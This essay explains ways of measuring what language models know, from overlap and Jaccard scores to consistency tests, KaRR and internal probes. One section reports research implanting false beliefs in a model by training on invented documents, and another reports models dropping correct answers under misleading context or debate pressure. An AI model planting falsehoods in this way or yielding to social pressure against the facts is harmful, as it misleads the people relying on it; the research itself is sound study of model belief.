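# Measuring a machine's knowledge by the overlap between its beliefs and the facts

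## Knowledge as the overlap between beliefs and facts

The overlap measure of knowledge equates how much a system knows with the number of true things it believes. To apply it, one takes everything the system believes about some subject, takes everything true about that subject that the system ought to know, and counts the items that appear in both collections. In symbols,

K = |B ∩ T|

where B is the belief set, T is the truth set, the sign ∩ picks out the members that two sets share, and the vertical bars give the number of members. A chemistry program with 500 beliefs, 450 of which are in the truth set, scores K = 450. The appeal is that every system gets a single number, so that someone choosing between two chatbots for legal work could simply compare their scores on law.

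The machine's beliefs and the facts are both sets of propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, as distinct from its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition in two languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* stipulates that propositions are both the things different believers can share and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The overlap measure needs them in both roles, because the two sets can have members in common only if what a machine believes is the same sort of thing as what is true.

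"Belief" here means less than it does in everyday speech. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude of regarding something as true, and their examples include 2 + 2 = 4 and Trenton's being the capital of New Jersey. Calling something a belief doesn't imply that the person doubts it or has reflected on it, and most of what a person believes is out of mind at any given moment. The correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a belief is true if it corresponds to the way things are, is enough to start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory's modern history to G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell at the start of the twentieth century. The domain is the subject matter being measured, such as organic chemistry or the city of New York. It limits which beliefs are counted, so a medical system gets no credit for its beliefs about football.

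No single person proposed the measure. The philosopher Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, calls it "a very natural approach" and sets it out in order to reject it. In Treanor's version, one person knows more than another if and only if she has more justified true beliefs. For a domain, only beliefs about that domain count, so Treanor knew more about New York in 2011 than in 2001 if Treanor's count of justified true beliefs about the city was higher in 2011. K drops the requirement that beliefs be justified, so it also counts true beliefs that are lucky guesses.

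K is meant to give each knower a number, but Treanor asks for less. One stone is harder than another if it can scratch the other and the other cannot scratch it, so we can order the two without assigning either an amount of hardness. Knowledge might work the same way, in which case a satisfactory account would only have to let us tell who knows more. The overlap measure has trouble even with this, as a small example will show.

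Examiners have long relied on this idea without writing down a formula. Hunt (2003), in *The concept of knowledge and how to measure it*, complained that tests of people treat a correct answer as a sign of knowledge and an incorrect one as a sign of ignorance, and proposed also recording how certain the test-taker is. Most factual tests of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, rest on the same assumption. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) offers 1,000 short questions as a measure of the knowledge a model holds in its parameters. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions, each about a single fact with one short answer, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. Each question stands for one member of T, and each correct answer adds one to the overlap.

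### Three machines

Suppose that a domain contains 100 facts and that an examiner asks one question about each. Machine A gives 40 right answers and stays silent on the other 60 questions. Machine B answers everything, 60 questions rightly and 40 wrongly. Machine C gets 60 right and 10 wrong and stays silent on 30. If each answer counts as a belief, machine A has 40 beliefs, machine B has 100 and machine C has 70. (The letter in machine B's name has nothing to do with the set B.)

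The bare count ignores how many facts there were to know and how many falsehoods came along with the truths. Ratios bring these in:

- Coverage, |B ∩ T| / |T|, is the share of the facts that the machine believes.
- Belief accuracy, |B ∩ T| / |B|, is the share of the machine's beliefs that are true.
- The Jaccard ratio, |B ∩ T| / |B ∪ T|, takes its name from the botanist Paul Jaccard. It divides the overlap by the number of propositions that are in at least one of the two sets. It reaches 1 only if the machine believes all the facts and nothing else.

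The denominator of the Jaccard ratio is the 100 facts plus one falsehood for each wrong answer, so it is 100 for machine A, 140 for machine B and 110 for machine C.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / silent | 40 / 0 / 60 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 |
| Overlap | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Coverage | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Belief accuracy | 100% | 60% | 86% |
| Jaccard ratio | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

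Machines B and C tie on overlap, and machine A comes last. Coverage always gives the same ranking as overlap here, because all three machines are compared against the same 100 facts. Belief accuracy puts machine A first and machine B last, and the Jaccard ratio gives the order C, B, A. Machine A can therefore rank first or last, depending on what the overlap is divided by. Machine C does at least as well as machine B on every measure, because it has the same 60 truths and 30 fewer errors. The measures disagree about whether machine A or machine B ranks higher, and that question probably has no general answer. A pharmacist checking doses would want machine A for its accuracy, while a pub quiz team would want machine B because it covers more of the facts.

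Cheng and colleagues use coverage, which they call "accuracy", as their main score. They also report belief accuracy ("attempted accuracy") and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. F1 is 0.57, 0.60 and 0.71 for the three machines. It always ranks machines in the same order as the Jaccard ratio, because the Jaccard ratio equals F1 / (2 − F1), which rises whenever F1 does.

Their results contain reversals like the one between machines A and B. In their own example, which compares two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 had higher coverage than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), but GPT-5 declined to answer far more often and had higher belief accuracy (64.3% to 58.2%). This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the coverage gap is smaller than the margin of error of about two points either way. The reversal is clearer between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 30.6% of the facts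 and GPT-5 mini only 16.0%, but GPT-5 mini declined about two questions in three, and 49.6% of its answers were right, against 32.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Another solution is to subtract wrong answers from right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does this for 36 models, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and gives the result as a percentage of all the questions. A model loses no points for declining to answer, or for an answer that is nearly right but lacks the required detail. Machines A, B and C would score 40, 20 and 50, a ranking that none of the measures in the table produces. When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest coverage, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, at only 4.8, with 36% coverage.

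Models have improved a great deal since. Claude Fable 5.2 leads both lists on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the live results page of the company that runs the test. Its index of 67 and coverage of 79% imply wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. But Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. By that measure, machine A (0%) would rank ahead of machine C (25%) and machine B (100%).

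Extreme cases show that a ratio can differ greatly from what a person would call knowledge. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011), a work of mathematical logic, identifies a machine with the set of things it knows and describes two degenerate machines. One, asked to list its knowledge, lists nothing. The other lists every formula, including the denial of each truth. In the 100-fact domain, the second machine would hold 200 beliefs, half of them true. Its overlap and coverage would be perfect, although nobody could learn anything from it, and its Jaccard ratio would be 0.50, higher than machine A's or machine B's. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives it a score of zero. But the silent machine also scores zero, and Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that abstained from every question would have placed fourth among their 36.

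### Listed beliefs and learned beliefs

The example used answers as a stand-in for beliefs, but this is unnecessary for machines whose beliefs are stored as a list. Engineers who build a knowledge base by hand write its contents one statement at a time in a formal language. *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) accordingly defines a knowledge base as a finite set of formulae, and assumes that no two are logically equivalent, so that one belief in two wordings does not count twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical robot with a sentence in its memory that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When asked which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence and works out a reply. Reading the file is enough to find out what is in B, but it leaves open how to treat statements that follow from the list and are not on it.

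A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. It adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next in a passage. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. A fact that occurs often in the training text changes the weights, but no one can point to a line in a file that records it.

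Suppose a user asks such a model for the capital of Australia. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. The network passes these through many layers of arithmetic, which mix information between the tokens in ways that depend on the weights. It then outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is its score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If we treat each name as one token for simplicity, "Canberra" might receive 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a marker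 that ends the answer. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning in the same way before they answer.

Whether a procedure like this involves beliefs at all is open to dispute. Philosophers discussed a version of the problem with chess programs decades before today's language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, taken from Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, in which a program almost always tries to get its queen out early, though its code contains no instruction to do so and nothing from which one could quickly derive one. People who think belief requires a stored representation will hesitate to say the program believes it should bring the queen out, while those who think belief is a pattern in behaviour have less reason to hesitate.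 The overlap measure can be applied to a language model only if something like the second view is acceptable, or if someone finds the representations inside the weights.

Even then, it is unclear exactly what belongs in B. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and its answers are drawn at random, about one in ten will be some other city, and it is not obvious whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital, mostly believes it, or has no settled belief. Answers can vary even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The gap between what a model states and what its weights contain is larger. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) reports that researchers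 at Google and the Technion found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall a third without extra reasoning.

Anyone who applies the formula therefore has to decide whether B contains what a model says once, what it says reliably, or what it has encoded and may never say. They also have to choose which facts to include in T. Cheng and colleagues took questions that reflect what users ask and required support for the answers in Wikipedia, while Jackson and colleagues drew on professional fields such as law and medicine. A model can do well on one list and badly on the other. Counting the members of B ∩ T assumes that beliefs come in separate units and that each unit is worth the same, but Treanor disputes both assumptions. False beliefs don't lower |B ∩ T| itself, and how much they lower a score based on it depends on the ratio or penalty chosen. The formula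 also counts a lucky guess as knowledge if the machine believes it, but most philosophers hold that knowledge requires more than true belief.

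## Finding out what a language model believes from its answers

The simplest way to fill the belief set B is to ask the machine about sentences and record the ones it affirms. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) formalizes this with a "belief machine", which is any program with two functions. TELL takes the machine's current state and a sentence, and returns the machine's new state. ASK takes a state and a sentence and returns yes or no, always in a finite time. The belief set in state S is every sentence φ for which ASK(S, φ) = yes. Because the machine may do some inference before it answers, B can contain sentences that nobody told it. For example, a machine that has been told that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs should answer yes to "Fido is a dog".

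Kaplan and Schubert count as beliefs only the conclusions that come easily and automatically. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime would claim to have known the answer for years, even if they had never considered the question. They would have to work out the answer for 97, and would then say they know it now. This distinction is less clear for language models, which recall some facts only after extra reasoning.

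Applying the definition to a language model is itself a problem. A belief machine keeps ASK apart from TELL, and its questions are sentences of a formal logic. A language model has a single input, the prompt, which contains the question, the instructions and the earlier conversation. An examiner therefore can't ask a question without also giving the model new text, which may change the answer.

### One wording or several

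Fabio Petroni and colleagues published the best-known early protocol, LAMA, in 2019. They took facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Germany, capital, Berlin), and turned each one into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __". They counted the model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that this rule requires the model to succeed with only one wording. In their example, a model that fills the gap with Berlin may still complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with Hamburg.

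Suppose an examiner asks a model for the capital of Australia in five wordings, and it answers "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice. The overlap between the model's beliefs and the facts depends on the criterion for counting an answer as a belief.

| An answer enters B if the model gives it in | Beliefs in B | Overlap | Belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| any wording | Canberra, Sydney | 1 | 50% |
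| most wordings | Canberra | 1 | 100% |
| all wordings | none | 0 | undefined |

LAMA in effect uses the lenient rule, but only for right answers. Applying the rule to wrong answers too would give the model two beliefs that can't both be true, that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that Sydney is. Under the strict rule, the model has no belief about the capital, which is odd because it gets the question right more often than not.

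The overlap also depends on how many wordings the examiner uses for each fact. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of its other answers, and the examiner tests 100 facts in five wordings each. The expected overlap would be about 99 facts if one correct answer is enough, 68 if most answers must be correct, and 8 if all must be. With ten wordings, the 99 would rise to almost 100 and the 8 would fall below one. Answers to similar questions presumably aren't independent, which would narrow the gap, but a score for "consistent" knowledge still means little without the number of wordings.

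It is also not always clear what counts as a rewording. Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, correctly gave Shakespeare's job as playwright, but when he was called the "Swan of Avon", it answered boatman. It may not have recognised the nickname. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) uses the example of Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus. Someone can agree that Hesperus is bright this evening and deny that Phosphorus is, although the two sentences express the same proposition. Parikh concludes that we can't equate states of belief with propositions. This is a problem for |B ∩ T|, which needs both sets to contain the same kind of thing. In practice, an examiner can mostly avoid this problem by rewording only the relation, not the names. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with ParaRel, a set of hand-written paraphrases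 for 41 relations.

### KaRR

Counting right answers also rewards guesswork, however many wordings the examiner tries. A model that has never come across the actor Jean Marais may say that Marais's native language is French because the name looks French. Some early models gave "America" as the likeliest birthplace whoever the question was about. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, designed a score called KaRR, for Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, that discounts such guesses. A risk ratio compares how likely an event is in a group exposed to something with how likely it is in an unexposed group. Here the event is that the model produces the right object o, and the "exposure" is naming the subject s or the relation r:

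KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ]

The numerator P(o | s, r) combines the model's probabilities over many wordings of the prompt and many names for the object, so both "playwright" and "dramatist" count. The denominator P(o | s) averages over prompts that keep Shakespeare and vary the relation ("Shakespeare married a ..."). P(o | r) averages over prompts that keep the relation and vary the person ("Dante worked as a ...").

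As an invented example, suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 as Shakespeare's occupation, 0.01 across other relations and 0.012 as the occupation of people in general. The ratios are 30 and 25, so KaRR is √750, or about 27. Now suppose the model gives "America" a probability of 0.30 as one person's birthplace, 0.01 across other relations and 0.30 as anybody's birthplace. The ratios are 30 and 1, so KaRR is only about 5.5. The model is equally confident of both answers, but KaRR is lower for the second because naming the person did not change the probability.

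Dong and colleagues counted a fact as known if its KaRR was above 22. They chose this threshold so that the share of a 200-fact sample counted as known for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, matched the share human raters thought it knew. They then tested 20 models on 10,691 facts covering 600 relations, with an average of nearly six wordings per relation. The share of facts counted as known ranged from 3% for T5-large to 23% for the 175-billion-parameter OPT. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Further training to follow instructions could lower the score. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 13.9%, while Alpaca, which was built from LLaMA, scored 8.2%. Vicuna, also built from LLaMA, was trained on the output of a more knowledgeable model and scored 19.5%.

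These models are many generations old, so the comparison between methods is now more interesting than the scores. Dong and colleagues created false statements by replacing the right object in a fact with a common wrong one, then checked how many each method counted as known. A version of LAMA that accepts any of a model's top ten answers counted 64% of the false statements as known, compared with 3.8% for LAMA with only the top answer and 1.9% for KaRR. KaRR also agreed better, though still not closely, with human ratings of what GPT2-XL knew about 410 facts, with a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.17 for LAMA's top answer.

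A high KaRR is arguably not evidence of belief in the ordinary sense, because the score measures how much the question raises the probability of the right answer, and that probability can still be tiny. If it rose from 0.0005 to 0.02 on both comparisons, KaRR would be 40, well above the threshold, but the model would output something else 98% of the time. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which outsiders often can't get.

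### Belief in the consequences

All these rules treat each fact on its own. Fierro and colleagues define a much stricter notion, belief⁺, which follows the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that a belief exists only within a system of beliefs. A model believes⁺ a proposition p if and only if:

1. it believes p, meaning that it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives (Berlin as against Hamburg or Munich);
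2. it believes every proposition q that follows logically from p; and
3. it believes no proposition q that implies that p is false.

Condition 1 compares p with its rivals because a model may give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. Condition 3 rules out the model that gives both Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital, provided the model also accepts that a country has only one capital.

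Condition 2 is too strict because every proposition has endless implications. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" implies "Canberra is the capital of Australia or the moon is made of cheese". Every proposition also implies every logical truth, so a model that fails to assent to even one long and tangled logical truth doesn't believe⁺ anything. Condition 3 can have the same effect. A contradiction implies everything, so a single unnoticed self-contradictory belief would rule out all the others. The overlap between the belief⁺ set and the facts is therefore almost certainly zero for every language model and every person.

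Logicians call this demand logical omniscience. Parikh traces it to the standard formal account of belief, on which an agent believes whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible. On this account, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows all the theorems. No machine could meet this demand, since Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it follows from the axioms. People miss much simpler consequences. Parikh cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got the price of the ball wrong (it is 5 cents). Parikh also sees an advantage in not drawing every conclusion, since a person with conflicting beliefs who did so would end up believing everything.

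Parikh instead describes the failures. A belief state is incomplete if the agent endorses some sentences but not something that follows from them, and incoherent if the agent denies what follows. This distinction applies well to language models. A model that says Canberra is Australia's capital but has no answer to "Is Sydney the capital?" is in a better state than one that says both cities are.

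Researchers have mostly settled for checking a few consequences. Fierro and colleagues describe tests for models whose weights someone has edited to say that Lionel Messi plays for a new team. The examiner also checks whether the model has updated Messi's league and country of residence. These are not strictly logical consequences, since a footballer could live abroad, but they are the ones a user would care about. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected more, with about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. A model that always gets the main question right, and gets two related questions right 100% and 25% of the time, scores 0.5. The score is closer to a measure of how much the model knows about related facts than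 to a pure test of consistency, because a model with a coherent but mistaken picture of the subject would score badly.

### Whether the answers are beliefs

Some philosophers think that all of this sorts answers and leaves belief untouched. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is happy to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive, because the idea of belief is bound up with behaviour. It is tempting to reply that models plainly know that Paris is the capital of France, and that whatever knows something also believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects this argument as too simple. A model's internal states might represent the world without being beliefs, since a belief is defective if it is false and other representations need not be. (Imagining that it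 is raining is no mistake on a dry day.)

Schwitzgebel argues nearly the opposite in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He holds that what someone believes depends entirely on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, and that the deep architecture is irrelevant. If only behaviour matters, language models may soon count as believers. On this view, testing a model in many wordings and settings does more than collect evidence about its beliefs, because having a belief consists in the pattern of responses.

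Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think it is a live possibility that models have beliefs, but doubt that behaviour alone will reveal them. To the objection that a language model only predicts text, they reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still get a lot of things right. But the usual tools for finding out what someone thinks don't work on models. An economist can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet the person takes. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein would therefore look for a representation of truth in the model's internal activity, and they propose four standards for it, each a matter of degree:

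- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about things we would expect the model to have true beliefs about.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should come out the same.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

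Accuracy seems a questionable criterion for belief, because if a state has to be mostly true to count as a belief, a high belief accuracy is partly built into the definition. Herrmann and Levinstein reduce this problem by requiring accuracy only on settled, easy questions, much as someone learning an unknown language would start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. Once an examiner has used these questions to find the model's belief representation, they can use it on harder questions, where the model may well be wrong.

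In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against the four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering the representation reliably changed what they did next. Training the detection method on varied data gave a representation that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which fits the trouble models have with reworded questions.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that a state could pass all four tests and still not be a belief. It might be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence in court without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the setting changes, whereas acceptance shifts with what is at stake. Researchers therefore have to vary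 the setting and watch what the model does to tell the two apart. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but argue that the experiments used to measure them may not be tracking them at all.

### Answers under pressure

Friedman and Duede's test is demanding, and models often do badly when researchers try something like it. Xu and colleagues found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Many of the answers were therefore fragile, even though the model had been right every time. Xu and colleagues' neighbour score helps to identify these answers. In further tests, again using only questions the model had always answered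 correctly, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the 35% of facts with the highest neighbour scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed similar gaps. Misleading context therefore did less damage when a model knew the surrounding facts, but it still lowered accuracy.

The damage can also vary widely between subjects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports tests of Google's Gemma 3 27B before and after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual tradition. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general facts, from 90% to 63.3% on questions about the model's own identity, and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of this. The same model scored 11.8% on general facts after an "opposite day" prompt, but that was because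 it was playing along, not because it had lost its beliefs.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports large shifts in the opinions models state. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Grok 4 did so in 27.2% of cases after reading political texts. When GPT-5 did its own research on political topics, it changed its position in only 1.7% of cases. These results are weak evidence about how firmly models hold factual beliefs, because the truth set has no agreed answer to compare with most of these opinions.

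A changed answer is hard to interpret because the model may have found an argument convincing or may be deferring to the user. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes a way to separate these cases. A model writes an argument for a wrong option, and the experimenters then show it to a model that has just answered correctly, without any "are you sure?" or other social pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests whether a model that gave way can still produce the fact in new wordings or after edits to the conversation. If it can, removing the fact from B because of one bad conversation would be a mistake.

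### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false beliefs and tested how deeply it held them. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

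Researchers compared three ways of trying to make a language model believe a falsehood. The first put a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second, AlphaEdit, directly altered the weights that link a subject to an object. The third trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

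To see whether a belief spread, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model that thinks cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether the belief held up when challenged, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Claude 4 Sonnet judged which version of the facts each answer fitted, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

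The persuasive instruction influenced even the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the falsehood when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The invented documents produced beliefs that spread to the indirect tasks and mostly survived challenges, except for the most absurd ones. Extra reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B and six false facts, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. A notice at the top of every document saying it was false weakened only the absurd beliefs.

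Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model trained on documents was only pretending to believe the falsehoods by comparing it with an ordinary model told to pretend they were true. The ordinary model pretended well on open questions but poorly once it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the trained model barely changed its answers. This is decent evidence that the training did more than teach the model to pretend. The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the original model already found many of the false versions plausible. Methods that read internal activity could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, though not the most plausible ones.

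These experiments make robustness a reasonable test of whether a claim belongs in B, but not of whether it is true. They also show that a belief can be robust in one kind of task and missing in another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether an examiner included the law in B would therefore depend on which of these tasks they set.

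## Facts a model encodes but does not state

A belief set built from a model's answers can leave out facts that the model has stored. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B usually answers BMW. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. If a second prompt asks whether "Volvo Buses" would be a correct answer, the model gives that a probability of 98%. It also gives "BMW Group" 98%, so having it check answers one at a time doesn't separate the right answer from the wrong one. The example comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which defines what it means for a model to hold a fact and then examines whether models hold more facts than they express.

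### Ranking the candidates

On their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. They take a fact with a subject, a relation and an object (Australia, capital, Canberra) and consider every wording of the question, every way of writing the right answer, and every plausible wrong answer, meaning anything else of the same type, such as another city. A scoring function uses information from the model to give each answer a number. For a single wording q,

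k(q) = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The fact's score, k, is the average of k(q) over all the wordings. The original symbol is a capital K, which would clash with the symbol for the overlap. The model has perfect knowledge of the fact if k = 1, which requires every right answer to rank above every wrong one in every wording.

The result depends on the scoring function. An external function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use the activity inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average k than every external function, by a margin too large to be chance.

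Suppose an examiner asks for the capital of Australia and considers one right answer and four wrong ones. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Brisbane | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Perth | 0.04 | 0.10 |

There are four pairs. On the external score, Canberra ranks above every city except Sydney, so k(q) is 3/4. On the internal score it ranks above all four, so k(q) is 1. If a second wording also moves Melbourne above Canberra on the external score and leaves the internal order unchanged, the external k is the average of 0.75 and 0.50, which is 0.625. The internal k is still 1, which is 60% higher. If no other external function does better, and the same thing happens across many facts, the model has hidden knowledge. A test based only on its answers would mostly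 record the false belief that Sydney is the capital.

A function that scored answers at random would average a k of 0.5, so only the top half of the scale is useful, and a k of 0.625 does not mean that the model knows 62.5% of the facts. Perfect knowledge is closer to the measure needed to compute the overlap, because it gives a yes or no for each fact.

### Reading the model's internal activity

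Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. They chose questions with too many possible answers for guessing to work well: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. Another model graded the answers.

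They tried three external scores: the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability it assigns to "correct" when asked to check the answer. The third did best in every setting. For the internal score they used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. When a model reads a question and an answer, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers set the weights by training the probe on 2,000 other questions.

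The probe beat the best external score for every model and question type. The average relative gap in k was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. A rise in k from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap, but it would not mean that the model knew 40% more facts. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, the larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Luck explains some of these cases. A random ranking puts the correct answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 20% for four wrong answers. Judging by the marking data, though, the average question about a spouse drew more than 200 different answers, which lowers the probability to less than 0.5%, so luck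 probably doesn't explain most of the 9%.

It is less clear that "perfect knowledge" amounts to belief. In the Volvo case, the probe ranked the two correct answers highest, so k was 1. But it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so it rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. A person who rated the answers this way would have a best guess but might well deny believing it.

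The practical benefit was small too. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but choosing the one with the highest output probability already gave 22.3%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The probe also missed many correct answers that were among them, since at least one of the 1,000 was correct for 44.3% of questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest, however, that the models may have produced some of these by guessing.

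The experiment also falls short of the definition in two ways. It used one wording per question, so it did not test whether the hidden knowledge remains when a question is reworded. And the definition requires the internal score to beat every external one, but the researchers could test only three. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap between the internal and external scores. The gap might also have been wider with a better probe, since they tried only one kind of internal score.

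### Whether the probe finds beliefs

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a probe as able to detect whether a model "believes" a statement. This description needs some defence, because researchers train probes on labels that record which answers are true, and a probe could succeed by learning something other than what the model believes.

A probe might learn facts from its training questions instead of reading them from the model. If those questions mentioned the same authors and books as the test questions, the probe could memorise who wrote what. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subjects or objects appeared in both sets. They also trained classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. These got between 49% and 51% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%, while the probe got 64%. This is good evidence that the information came from the model, although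 the probe's score is modest.

A probe might also learn to recognise questions that are easy for the model, or answers that the model is likely to give. The researchers reduced the first risk by training the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly and by comparing answers to the same question. They reduced the second by taking the wrong answers from the model's own output, so that these were also answers the model might give.

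These controls don't show that the probe would work on another subject. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in the answers of four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The probes did well on the kind of question they were trained on. For one version of Mistral 7B on trivia, a probe that read the activity at the answer itself scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. The score is the chance that a method rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. On a different dataset, a probe usually still beat guessing but rarely beat the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

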